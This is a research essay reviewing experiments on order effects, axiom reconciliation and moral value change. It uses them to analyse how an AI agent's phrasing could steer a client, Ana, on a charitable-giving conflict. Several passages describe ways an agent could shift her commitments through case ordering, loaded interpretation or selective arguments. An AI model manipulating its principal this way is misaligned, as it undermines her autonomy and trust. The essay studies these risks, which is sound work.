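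Schwitzgebel and Cushman ended their 2012 questionnaire by asking whether people accepted the doctrine of double effect, which can justify treating Switch and Push differently. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first accepted it, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. The difference grew when the researchers combined this order with the order of a second pair of cases, about whether reckless conduct is worse when it happens to do harm. When both pairs were ordered to encourage people to distinguish the cases, 70% of philosophers accepted the doctrine, compared with 28% when both were ordered to discourage it. Among respondents with a doctorate in philosophy who specialised or were competent in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

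Schwitzgebel's explanation is that the order of the cases influenced these philosophers' verdicts, and that many of them then chose a principle to justify those verdicts. If that is right, an agent could change Ana's rule without arguing against it, just by bringing up a few cases in an order that suits its aim and letting her work out what she must believe. The non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine did not depend on order, perhaps because they didn't see how the doctrine applied to the boxcar cases.

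But Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find the effect on the principle in their 2015 follow-up. Among philosophers, 59% accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original effect. The order of cases still affected verdicts. Respondents gave Push and Switch the same rating 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% of the time when it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that they used different extra cases in the new questionnaire and told half the participants to reflect, and that only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones without already knowing about such research. Those are fair points, but an agent should treat the effect on verdicts as well established and the effect on principles as doubtful.

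Telling Ana to take her time might not help much. In the 2015 study, the researchers told some participants to reflect and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but order affected their verdicts just as much.

*Query theory* is one explanation for why the first item matters. As Leong (2017) describes it, people who read that beef is "lean" first look for points in its favour, and so find more of them than if they had started with its faults. Similarly, "Shall I move it?" might lead Ana to start with reasons for moving the gift, and she may stop looking before she considers her father.

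### Being asked why

An agent who wants to be fair might ask Ana, "Why does the hospice matter to you?" This sounds more respectful than "Shall I move it?", but it favors whatever she can put into words. Her rule is already in words, while her attachment to the hospice may consist largely of things that are hard to offer as reasons, like the night nurse who kept the radio on for her father.

Explaining a preference can change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste brands of strawberry jam and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than those who had simply tasted. In a second study, with 243 students choosing college courses, those who had analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion. According to JoVE's summary, *Thinking Too Much Impairs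 Decision-Making*, the suggested explanation is that people who look for reasons concentrate on features that are easy to notice but don't matter much. In a related 1993 study by Wilson and other colleagues, students who had to give reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it a few weeks later.

None of this shows that explaining favours principles, because students have no principle about jam to fall back on. The comparison with experts also depends on the experts being right, and nobody is an expert on how much Ana owes a hospice.

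Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017) provide some support for the step from reasons to principles in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*. They randomly assigned 300 people to three groups. One group could divert a boxcar to save three people, which would kill one, and 75.5% said they would. Another could drop a man through a trapdoor to save five, and 41% said they would. The third group faced both emergencies at once and had time to use at most one switch. In that group, 45% chose to drop the man, 37.2% chose to do nothing and only 18.1% chose to divert the boxcar.

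People can easily say why they would drop the man ("it saves the most lives") or do nothing ("I won't kill anybody"). Once both options are available, the only principle that supports diverting is the doctrine of double effect. Lombrozo (2009) observes that the doctrine fits the pattern of people's judgments, but that people almost never mention it when asked to justify them. Barak-Corren and Bazerman conclude that when people have to reconcile conflicting intuitions, they turn to principles they can readily state.

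The fall from 75.5% to 18.1% exaggerates the effect, because the third group had an extra option that saved more lives. If everyone willing to drop the man would also have diverted the boxcar when that was the only choice, then 41% of people would do either and 34.5% would divert but not drop. Faced with both emergencies, the 41% would presumably save the five. On this rough calculation, comparing the cases accounts for a fall from about 34.5% to 18%, and the extra option accounts for the rest. Even that smaller fall is uncertain, because each group had only about 100 people. The researchers also didn't ask anyone in this experiment to write down a reason, so the role of explanation is their interpretation.

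However, a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman offers evidence on the other side. They asked one group to consider arguments for and against each action, and that group gave the two trolley cases the same rating 39% of the time, compared with 54% for everyone else. Thinking about the arguments seems to have led them to draw more distinctions, which in Ana's case would mean making an exception for the hospice.

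Much depends on whether she can state a reason for the gift. If she tells the agent "they looked after my father when I couldn't", she has put her judgment into words about as easily as her rule. If she can only say "it just feels right", she may start to doubt the gift, though the feeling is no weaker than before the agent asked.

### Ana's two messages

The table shows which way each channel would probably push Ana, assuming she trusts the agent. Order and grammar have separate rows because they would probably push her in different directions.

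| | "Your hospice gift breaks your rule. Shall I move it?" | "Your rule would end your hospice gift. Shall I change the rule?" |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the conflict | Weakly towards moving the gift, the only exception mentioned | Same |
| Implied advice | Towards moving the gift | Towards changing the rule |
| Treating the conflict as a fault | Away from leaving both standing | Same |
| Order | Towards keeping the gift, which comes first | Towards keeping the rule, which comes first |
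| Grammar | Towards moving the gift, which offends against the rule | Towards changing the rule, which threatens the gift |
| Having to explain a "no" | Towards moving the gift, if she can't say why it matters | Towards changing the rule, if saying "no" feels harder than agreeing |

Which noun comes first probably matters less than the verb and the question at the end. In the trolley studies, people read and judged a whole case before they saw the next one, whereas Ana will read either message in about three seconds.

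Under the first message, every influence on the choice between the gift and the rule, apart from order, favours moving the gift. The second message's question and grammar favour changing the rule, but the hospice is still the only exception in view, and Ana can defend the rule without having to think of anything new by replying "no, the money does more good elsewhere". The first message would therefore probably shift more donors towards the rule than the second would shift away from it. This is a guess, because these experiments used different tasks and measured different things, so their numbers can't be added together or weighed against each other.

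The guess also depends on how much Ana trusts the agent. Suppose she learns that the malaria programme pays the agent a commission. "Shall I move it?" would then sound like a sales pitch, and she might keep the gift where it is to avoid being deceived. The second message would become more persuasive, because the agent would be offering to protect the hospice despite the commission.

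## Which side gives way in choices about risk

Economists have run experiments that put people in a position close to Ana's. Participants endorse a general rule for choosing between gambles, choose between some gambles, and are then shown the rule beside the choices that break it. They can change the choices, give up the rule, or keep both. Unlike most of the researchers described so far, these economists point out the conflict to participants and record what they do about it.

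The experiments don't match Ana's case perfectly. She has lived by her rule for years, while most participants first saw theirs less than an hour before breaking it. They also had only a few dollars at stake, whereas her choice affects a hospice. But the rules in the experiments are exact, so there is little room to dispute whether a choice breaks one. Experimenters also usually pay participants according to their answers, which gives them a reason to report their real preferences.

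### An easy rule and a contested one

Economists call these rules *axioms* because expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, is based on them. Some are much easier to accept than others.

Under *transitivity*, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, use three gambles to show how a person might come to break it. A single draw decides which column pays:

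| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Gamble B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Gamble C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Suppose someone who wants to avoid regret compares the gambles two at a time. They take B over A, because A might pay €5 when B would have paid €14. They take C over B, because B might pay €3 when C would have paid €9. Then they take A over C, because C might pay €9 when A would have paid €24, so their preferences form a circle. In a 1991 experiment that used the same gambles with half the amounts, in pounds, 21 of 100 people made exactly these three choices.

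The usual objection to circular preferences is that they make a person easy to exploit. Someone who holds gamble A and would pay ten cents for each swap they prefer will trade A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up with the gamble they started with and 30 cents less.

*Independence* is more controversial. If someone prefers one gamble to another, they should still prefer it after both have the same chance of turning into some third gamble. This is a close relative of the axiom that Savage broke over lunch with Allais. Herweg and colleagues used a smaller version of Allais's choices:

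- **Choice 1.** Either €15 for certain, or a 30% chance of €24, a 50% chance of €15 and a 20% chance of nothing.
- **Choice 2.** Either a 50% chance of €15, or a 30% chance of €24.

Taking the certain €15 in Choice 1 and the chance of €24 in Choice 2 violates independence, though the combination is tempting. The reasoning is much like the reasoning that changed Savage's mind. Each choice is equivalent to a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the person gets €15 in Choice 1 and nothing in Choice 2, whichever gamble they take. If it lands tails, both choices are between €15 for certain and a 60% chance of €24, so the person should take the safer option in both or the riskier option in both.

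Allais thought the tempting pattern was reasonable. Taking the risk means giving up a certainty only in Choice 1. Someone who turns down a sure €15 and gets nothing will blame themselves, but if they get nothing in Choice 2, they might well have got nothing with the other option too.

### Arguing with people

In the classic 1974 test, Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Allais's, showed each person an argument for the position they had not taken, and let them choose again. Breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern, whereas most of those who broke it would have corrected themselves if they had reacted as Savage did.

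The original test is weak evidence because it involved only 29 people making imaginary choices. Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated it with 147 people and real payments, which Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) count as a successful replication in *Reconsidering mistakes*. Participants who had broken the axiom read Savage's argument for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. Sixty people broke the axiom before reading the arguments, and 61 did afterwards.

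The number of people violating the axiom barely changed, even though 65 of the 147 switched sides. Of the 60 people who read Savage's argument, 32 came to accept the axiom, while 33 of the other 87 abandoned it. Some of them may have switched only because they liked the gambles about equally, but that doesn't explain why the violations became so one-sided. At first, the violations were split about evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse. After the arguments, 50 people chose Allais's pattern and 11 chose the reverse.

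People fairly often gave way to the argument they read. Of those who read Savage's argument, 53% switched to his pattern, and 36% of those who read Allais's switched to his. An agent who sent each client one of the two arguments could change many of their decisions while barely changing the totals across all clients.

These participants had not endorsed independence beforehand, so the experimenters confronted them with somebody else's principle, which is closer to giving advice than to pointing out a conflict.

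### A rule of one's own

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any gambles. They suspected that people who hear a rule from an expert might change their choices out of embarrassment. Someone who has already endorsed the rule is, in effect, taking their own advice. The 110 participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and the experiment had three steps.

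In the first step, participants looked at 18 rules, shown as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles. For each rule they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, and if that decision came up for payment, it took effect. The instructions told them not to select a rule if it might sometimes deny them their favourite option. Six of the rules were axioms. Besides transitivity and independence, these were:

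- *irrelevant alternatives*: someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are available;
- *stochastic dominance*: of two gambles, take the one with the better chance of reaching any given amount;
- *branch independence*: changing a part that two gambles share should not change which one a person prefers, as with the "heads" result in the coin toss;
- *consistency*: when the same choice comes up again, choose the same way.

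Six more rules were deliberately unappealing opposites, which Nielsen and Rehbeck call control axioms. Under one of them, a person who preferred A to B and B to C would get C. The last six were meaningless fillers. Participants selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to every rule they saw.

Next, participants made 33 choices between gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck took the gambles from earlier studies in which people had often broken the axioms, and their participants broke them too. Those who had endorsed an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

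In the final step, the *reconciliation stage*, whenever a participant's choices broke a rule they had selected, a screen showed the rule and the choices together and explained which choices would have followed the rule. The participant could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or do nothing. Any decision on the screen could determine their payment.

| Rule the choices broke | Number of violations | Changed the choices | Gave up the rule | Left both standing | Other |
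|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a real axiom, they changed the choices nearly four times as often as they gave up the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes, meaning that people would not stand by them once they understood what the axiom implied. They add that this doesn't make every violation a mistake.

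The opposites help check whether people changed their choices just because they were shown a conflict with a rule. Mostly, people didn't change their choices to fit these silly rules. But among conflicts with an opposite that people resolved one way or the other, they still sided with the silly rule 36% of the time. Some of those participants were probably confused, and some may simply like having a rule to follow, so the appeal of the axioms may not account for all of the 47%.

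A second experiment strengthens this worry. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the procedure online with 500 people, using only independence and its opposite. When choices conflicted with independence, people changed the choices 31% of the time and gave up the rule 24% of the time. For the nonsensical opposite, the figures were 31% and 22%. So at the last step participants deferred to independence no more than to its opposite, though three times as many had selected independence at the start.

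People who did badly on a short test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to give up the independence rule. Those who did well were about equally likely to do either. People who changed their choices also clicked sooner, after 28 seconds on average, versus 41 for those who gave up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that quick answers can reflect strong preferences, so the speed doesn't prove that anyone was careless. But if thinking harder generally led people to side with the rule, we would expect those who did well on the test to change their choices more often than those who did badly.

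One participant said the choices that conflicted with the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and changed them all to follow the rule. It is hard to call the original choices mistakes, because the participant had no firm preference between the gambles and used the rule to decide. This fits the constructed-preference view.

### The result differs by rule

The 47% is an average over very different axioms, and Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original data for each one separately. They compared how often people changed their choices to fit the axiom with how often they changed them to fit its opposite. They found a clear difference for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but no reliable difference for the other four axioms. With the original study's statistical method, there is also a clear difference for branch independence.

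Finding no difference isn't always evidence that people reject the axiom. Only 5% of participants had selected the opposite of consistency, so there was almost nobody to compare with. The evidence is stronger for independence, because the larger online experiment also found no difference.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people in the United States, using an analysis they had specified in advance. People who had endorsed the axiom and then broken it revised their choices to fit it 21% of the time, and withdrew their endorsement to fit their choices 7% of the time. The original laboratory result held up, but the effect was smaller. The laboratory rates had been about 71% and 17%, and the gap fell from 1.30 to 0.50 standard deviations.

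The lower rates don't show that the laboratory result was a fluke, because Bayle and colleagues had changed most of the gambles and online participants may have paid less attention. Of the online participants, 51% selected the nonsensical opposite, against 12% in the laboratory. Still, the share of violations that people corrected fell by more than two-thirds for the same axiom and much the same procedure, so neither study's correction rate is a reliable measure of how people feel about irrelevant alternatives.

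Bayle and colleagues suggest two explanations for why people would correct themselves for transitivity but not for independence. One is that independence is harder to follow, because it involves gambles whose prizes are other gambles, and people may not see that they have broken it even when a screen tells them. The other is that people understand independence and reject it, as Allais did. The percentages are consistent with both explanations, which have different consequences for a proxy. A principal who hasn't understood the conflict needs a better explanation, but one who understands it and still sides with the verdict should be left alone.

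### A different procedure and the opposite headline

Herweg and colleagues thought that the original procedure favoured the axioms. Any sensible rule looks good next to nonsense. Calling an axiom a "rule" may also suggest that people ought to obey it, and participants read in the written explanation that their choices were "inconsistent" with it. Ana's first message, which uses the phrase "breaks your rule", has the same slant.

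So they changed the procedure for an experiment at the University of Bonn in November 2022. They dropped the opposites and the fillers and kept four axioms: transitivity, stochastic dominance, consistency and branch independence. They called each axiom a "choice assistant", partly because they worried that German students would feel obliged to follow a rule. They displayed the gambles so that people could see what each would pay on the same draw, as in the table of gambles A, B and C. This makes the reasons for regret easy to spot. At the end, participants saw all their choices relating to an axiom together and could revise any of their decisions, including those that involved no conflict. The screen showed what they had chosen and what the assistant would have chosen, but didn't point out any disagreement.

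Endorsement of the branch independence axiom fell from 82% in Ohio to 40% in Bonn, and endorsement of consistency fell from 85% to 54%. Stochastic dominance remained popular, at 83%.

Herweg and colleagues then sorted 948 cases, one for each of 237 people on each of four axioms. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up not endorsing the axiom and still breaking it. About a quarter of the cases fitted one of these descriptions, and nearly 70% of those were intentional.

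The two headline figures measure different things, so they don't show a reversal of the Ohio result. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who had endorsed an axiom and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues also counted people who had never endorsed it, which made sense because they wanted to know whether people accept the axioms at all. Someone who rejects branch independence, breaks it and changes nothing has no principle–verdict conflict. Such cases make up about seven in ten of the intentional violations. Ana accepts her rule, so her agent can learn very little from these cases.

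Herweg and colleagues also report what happens when they leave those people out, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives the percentage of resolved conflicts in which the choice gave way and the rule survived, worked out from both teams' published figures:

| Axiom | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues, only people who first endorsed the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 58% | 87% |
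| Transitivity | 93% | about 56% |
| Consistency | 100% | about 56% |
| Branch independence | 100% | 38% |

In Bonn, then, people gave up their choice about as often as the rule when the conflict involved transitivity or consistency, and perhaps less often when it involved branch independence, though that difference could be chance. Some of these percentages are based on few cases, such as the 100% for branch independence in Ohio, which comes from only 12 resolved conflicts. But for three of the four axioms, people kept the rule much less often in Bonn than in Ohio, as one would expect if the Ohio procedure had favoured it.

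In Ohio, people changed choices that violated stochastic dominance in only 29% of cases, the lowest figure for any axiom. This is awkward for Herweg and colleagues, who argue that the Ohio gambles worked like optical illusions. One gamble paid $2, $16 or $19, with chances of 10%, 5% and 85%. Another paid $2, $3 or $19, with chances of 5%, 5% and 90%. On their account, people reading line by line notice that $16 beats $3 and take the first gamble, although the second is better overall. One would expect people to drop such a choice once somebody pointed out the illusion. Perhaps the explanation was hard to follow, since the Ohio diagram for stochastic dominance used gambles within gambles and the Bonn one did not.

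The comparison can't show that "inconsistent with the rule" pushes people towards the rule and that gentler wording doesn't. The teams studied different students in different languages, with different gambles, diagrams and screens, and nobody assigned people at random to one wording or the other. The effect of the wording therefore can't be calculated, and it could explain all of the difference in results or none of it.

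Herweg and colleagues varied the display, giving 122 people the table format, 115 a verbal format with the same information, and 112 the plain format from Ohio, which doesn't show what the two gambles would pay on the same draw. The plain format eliminated violations of stochastic dominance because it made the better gamble obvious. For the other axioms, the proportion of intentional violations stayed about the same across formats, so the display apparently had little effect on how people resolved conflicts once they arose.

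### Pressure to please the experimenter

A person who sees two of their answers side by side and is invited to reconsider may guess that the experimenter wants the answers to match. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) accept in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* that any such procedure creates this pressure, and they did more than most researchers to limit and measure it.

Researchers asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement. Students saw the same options described in different ways. For example, a 25% chance of a high income might also be described as two 50% chances in a row. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed both on screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in both questions or to choose differently. The student could then change either answer, both or neither.

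Benjamin and colleagues also broke independence down into simpler rules, so that students could judge whether each one appealed to them. About half the time, they invited students to reconsider answers that already agreed. If students were changing their answers just because they were asked, they would have changed these too. Among the 237 students who came back for a second session a few weeks later, they revised 46.0% of the answers that disagreed and only 1.9% of those that agreed.

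This check rules out a general urge to change answers when prompted, but not the pressure that matters most to Ana, which is the feeling that answers ought to match. A student who feels this will change two answers that differ and leave alone two that agree, which is what happened. The check therefore can't distinguish a student who spotted a mistake from one who thought inconsistency looks bad.

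By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and circular preferences from 38.1% to 5.3%. But inconsistencies involving one of the simpler rules, about whether outcomes that could have happened but didn't should matter, did not decline despite repeated prompts. This is some evidence that the other declines weren't just due to pressure to look consistent, since that pressure should have affected this rule too. The exception also fits the results from Bonn, where the gambles gave people a reason to think about what they might have won.

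The students had not endorsed any of these rules beforehand, so strictly speaking they were reconciling one judgment with another. The results show that people often remove an inconsistency once they see it, but they are weaker evidence of whether the students would have kept a principle they already held.

### When people keep both

In Ohio, people left 37% of their conflicts with the axioms standing. The screen already showed their earlier decisions, so they could keep them without doing anything. There is also some evidence of fatigue. People left conflicts standing 31% of the time at their first opportunity to revise for a given axiom and 40% at their last, though this difference could be chance. In a version where people paid a dollar to choose for themselves, and so selected more rules and faced more conflicts, the figure rose from 33% to 65%.

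Laziness isn't the whole explanation, though. Online, participants had to say whether they still wanted the rule and whether they still wanted their original choices, so they could no longer keep both by default. They still kept both in 40% of conflicts with independence.

Their answers may cover several of Ana's five resolutions. Some people probably wanted an exception. Nielsen and Rehbeck had them deal with each violation separately partly to let them keep a rule in general but break it once. Others may have doubted that there was a conflict, or seen one and not minded. The researchers' categories don't distinguish these responses, and the Bonn study's main comparison leaves them out because it counts only cases in which the rule and the choices ended up consistent with each other.

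Nielsen and Rehbeck call their reconciliation stage neutral, and it is by the standards of Ana's two messages, because it recommends nothing and lets people revise either side. Yet the same procedure produced very different results for transitivity and independence, and a procedure designed to be fairer to the choices produced different results again. A screen that treats both sides equally can still produce an uneven split, because people may have better reasons to keep some rules than others. But nobody observed what these participants would have decided if they had noticed the conflicts themselves, so it is unknown whether the screen was neutral in effect.

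Ana's agent could still use the Ohio figures to improve the short messages, neither of which offers to leave the rule and the gift as they are. When people in the Ohio study had that option, they chose it in more than a third of their conflicts with the axioms, almost three times as often as they gave up the rule.

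## Which side gives way in moral conflicts

Ana's conflict is a moral one, and people may be less willing to give up a moral conviction than a preference between two gambles. Psychologists have studied such conflicts less precisely than economists have studied gambles, and their results are mixed. In some experiments, people loosened a principle after making a judgment that conflicted with it. In others, they changed a particular commitment to fit their general idea of what sort of person they were.

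The psychologists also used different ways to draw people's attention to the conflicts. The mildest is *exposure*, in which a person sees both sides of the conflict and nobody comments on it. *Interpretation* names the conflict and also tells the person what it means, often what it reveals about them. Ana's agent might write, "Apparently your own gratitude matters more to you than children with malaria." An agent that favored the other side could write, "Apparently a formula matters more to you than the people who nursed your father."

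### A firm verdict and a popular principle

Most people agree that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Almost everyone also thinks it would be wrong to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, a case philosophers call Transplant. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) tested whether judging this case makes people agree less with the principle.

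They recruited 195 people online one morning and had them judge six short stories. One group's last story was Transplant, which the control group never saw. Everyone then rated six statements, starting with the principle, by moving an unmarked slider between "completely disagree" and "completely agree". About six hours later, 67 of them came back and rated the principle again. Those who had judged Transplant agreed with it less than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations in the morning and 0.59 in the afternoon, though the apparent fading could be due to chance.

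Horne and colleagues exposed participants to a conflict between their judgment and the principle but never told them about it, and added unrelated stories and statements to hide the connection. In a second experiment, which 117 people completed, some participants judged Transplant before anyone asked them about the principle, which they rated only in the afternoon. They too agreed with the principle less than their control group did.

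The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen person from the control group agreed with the principle more than a randomly chosen person from the Transplant group. If the case had no effect, the chance would be 50%. The figures for the first experiment are conversions from standard deviations and assume that the ratings follow a bell curve.

| | Straight after the stories | About six hours later |
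|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 71% | 66% |
| Second experiment, people who rated the principle twice | 82% | 80% |
| Second experiment, people who rated it only later | – | 67% |

These are large effects for one short story, but nobody rated the principle beforehand, so the "revision" is a difference between two groups rather than a change observed in individuals. Random assignment normally makes such groups comparable, but about two-thirds of the participants in each experiment didn't return for the second part, and the table excludes them even from the morning figures. The researchers found no reliable difference in morning ratings between those who dropped out and those who returned, though in the second experiment the difference was close to statistically significant.

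It is also unclear whether people changed their minds about the principle or only about what the sentence meant. Someone in the control group might take "whatever means necessary" to mean breaking down a door, while someone who has just read about a patient's organs will think of killing. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that people may have read the sentence in the weaker sense, but think it plausible that the words "life or death" brought killing to mind. The difference would matter to Ana, because if she never meant "each euro" to include what she owes the hospice, she is not giving up any of her principle when she says so.

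The order of the tasks may also have determined whether participants could change their verdict or the principle. They had already given their verdict on Transplant when they first saw the principle, so they could only adjust the principle. The students who wrote essays against their own opinions were in a similar position. If participants had endorsed the principle first, some might have changed their verdict, although most would probably have kept a verdict this firm.

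### Telling students what their values meant

The psychologist Milton Rokeach used a much more forceful method. In experiments at Michigan State University from 1966 onwards, he tried to make people aware of long-standing inconsistencies among their values that they had not noticed. He thought the important conflict was between people's view of themselves and how they saw their conduct, and that people change when this conflict makes them dissatisfied with themselves.

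McLellan (1974) describes the main procedure in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*. Students ranked 18 values in order of importance and guessed how other students at the university had ranked them. The experimenter then showed them the actual average rankings, in which freedom came first and equality eleventh, and said this suggested that students were "much more interested in their own freedom" than in other people's.

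Next, the students said where they stood on civil rights and saw a second table. It showed that students who supported civil rights and had taken part in the movement ranked freedom sixth and equality fifth, while unsympathetic students ranked freedom second and equality seventeenth. The experimenter suggested that opponents of civil rights might be "indifferent to other people's freedom", while supporters wanted freedom for everybody. The students compared their rankings with those in both tables and said whether they were satisfied with their own.

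Rokeach retested the participants after three weeks, after three to five months and after 15 to 17 months. On average, they ranked equality and freedom higher than before, while a control group that had only ranked its values showed no similar change. At the two later tests, their racial attitudes had also become more egalitarian than the control group's. During the 21 months after the session, they were more likely to take actions such as joining the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. Experiments in this field rarely affect behaviour outside the laboratory for so long.

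The message helped to create the conflict it described. Any ranking of 18 values has to put something first, and a student who puts freedom above equality might care about everyone's freedom. The ranking contradicts a student's belief that they are fair-minded only if it shows selfishness, and the experimenter supplied that interpretation. A student who accepted it could feel fair-minded again by moving equality up the list. Nobody suggested that "freedom" could include other people's freedom, which would have meant there was no conflict, or that a student might care less about equality than they had supposed.

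In Ana's terms, the students' view of themselves served as the principle, and they revised their ranking rather than that view. The comparison is only approximate, because ranking abstract words is different from judging a case.

### Taking the message apart

McLellan tried to find out which parts of the message produced the change. He tested the values of 300 students, randomly assigned them to one of five sessions three weeks later, and tested them again four weeks after that.

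| Session | Students ranked their own values | Students saw other students' rankings | Experimenter interpreted the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No interpretation | Yes | Yes | No |
| No rankings by others | Yes | No | Yes |
| No ranking of one's own | No | Yes | Yes |
| Control | Yes | Yes, with no value singled out | No |

He predicted that only the full message and the version that left out the student's own ranking would work, and his results were consistent with this. Messages that left out either the interpretation or the other students' rankings produced no significant change in how highly students valued freedom or equality.

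The session without interpretation is the most relevant to Ana's agent because it came close to naming the conflict and stopping there. The experimenter still drew attention to freedom and equality and their connection with civil rights, but then asked each student to write down what the figures meant, without saying that the student's ranking conflicted with anything. McLellan thought students needed the interpretation because people defend themselves against noticing an unflattering inconsistency, and usually explain it away if left to interpret the figures themselves.

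In his account, the other students' rankings make the test believable. People find it hard to rank abstract words and often suspect that their answers were close to random, so they can dismiss an awkward result. When they see that a familiar group's rankings look about right, they become persuaded that the words measure something real. McLellan couldn't say whether the information about the group had to be correct. Conformity is a simpler explanation. The average student ranked equality only eleventh, so students can't have been conforming to the average, but they might have copied the civil rights supporters in the second table, whom the experimenter had just described admiringly.

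The thesis is weak evidence on its own. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 60 students, and a real effect can easily fail to reach significance in a group that small. Finding a significant change in one group but not in another also doesn't establish that the two groups differed. McLellan worked under Rokeach's guidance, so this was hardly an independent test.

Another Michigan State student had altered the message two years earlier. One version replaced freedom with happiness, and students still ranked equality higher six weeks later, though their attitudes to civil rights didn't improve. Another version kept that change and also replaced civil rights with labour unions. It used genuine figures to make the same argument, since opponents of unions also ranked equality well below happiness. But the students who received it didn't differ significantly from a control group on any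 measure. If noticing an inconsistency were enough to change people's values, the version about unions should have worked too. The student concluded that the argument about civil rights worked because it made people feel selfish.

McLellan also discusses an experiment in which an interpretation had no lasting effect. Waddell tried to make Black students at a southern university more militant by telling them that people who ranked "a world at peace" first cared more about peace than about the oppression of Black people. Their rankings changed immediately, but the effect was gone when he tested other students from the same sessions three and six weeks later. McLellan suggests that Waddell misjudged how these students saw themselves, and that he asked them to give up one value to make room for another. That may be right, but researchers in this tradition hadn't yet measured how people saw themselves,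 so it was easy to explain a failure this way afterwards.

Hollen, by contrast, simply gave students part of a speech in which a well-known social psychologist argued that "a world of beauty" should be ranked higher. The students then ranked it higher, and the change persisted a month later among those he retested. McLellan argues that the speech contained the same elements as Rokeach's message. One could equally conclude that Rokeach's message was ordinary persuasion, and that the inconsistency mattered less than he thought.

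Grube (1976) tested the role of self-image more directly in *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*. He gave students who had ranked equality between 13th and 18th a message designed to raise its ranking. He expected the low ranking to clash with one group's self-image and to fit the other's. Five weeks later, only the first group ranked equality significantly higher. This supports Rokeach's idea that people change only in a direction that protects their self-esteem. But the experiment didn't test a message designed to lower equality's ranking, so it doesn't show whether one would have failed, or would have worked on people who took pride in being tough-minded.

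Interpretation is the most likely cause of the effect, at least when it threatens a person's flattering view of themselves. But the evidence is a few small studies from the 1970s, two of them student theses, and without replications this is only a plausible guess.

The long duration of Rokeach's effects is also somewhat suspect. In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin propose that a single challenge to someone's values usually has only a temporary effect, because people go back to living without thinking about their values much. They say the effect can last when the challenge makes a person think hard and connect the value with many parts of their life. They also describe experiments by Maio and Olson in which people changed their values after listing reasons for them, unless they already had well-developed reasons. If Ana adopted her rule because it sounded obviously right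 and has never had to defend it, asking for her reasons might weaken it.

### When people judge two cases together

Moral judgments can also conflict with one another without anybody stating a principle, as they did in the experiment by Barak-Corren and Bazerman in which people faced two boxcar emergencies at once. Few chose to divert the boxcar, though most people accept diverting it when they consider that option alone. Two further experiments tested how firmly the participants held the principles that seemed to guide them.

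In the second experiment, 62 people facing both emergencies chose to do nothing, as someone who believes one must never harm anyone would. The researchers then told them to assume they could no longer do nothing. Thirty-seven chose to drop a man in front of the boxcar, which saved more lives. Twenty chose to divert it, as one might expect from someone with that belief, since the death would then be a side effect. The other five repeated their first choice or gave no answer. The results were similar whether the researchers had asked what people *would* do or what they *should* do.

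Barak-Corren and Bazerman suggest that some of these people had done nothing because it was an easy way to avoid a hard decision. If so, their first answer looked like a principle but was closer to putting off the decision. Ana could also tell her agent "leave it as it is" because she wants to stop thinking about the question, and the agent might record this as a considered decision to keep both commitments.

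The third experiment asked 330 people about the morality of the two actions. People who saw only one emergency rated diverting 6.0 out of 10 and dropping 5.0. Those who compared the actions directly placed dropping ahead by 0.45 on a scale from −5 to 5. The reversal is small, and the true difference could be close to zero. But in *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues also found, across six studies with 719 participants, that changing how people evaluate two actions can reverse their moral ranking.

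In all three experiments, the verdict on diverting gave way, apparently to a principle that is easier to state, whereas with Transplant the principle gave way. Comparing the two actions may also have drawn attention to how many lives each saved.

### When people can't reject the judgment

The most recent of these experiments are about everyday beliefs. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave people a general rule, a fact, and new information that contradicted what the rule and the fact together implied. For example, people might learn that anyone who is worried finds it hard to concentrate, that a particular person is worried, and that this person is concentrating without difficulty.

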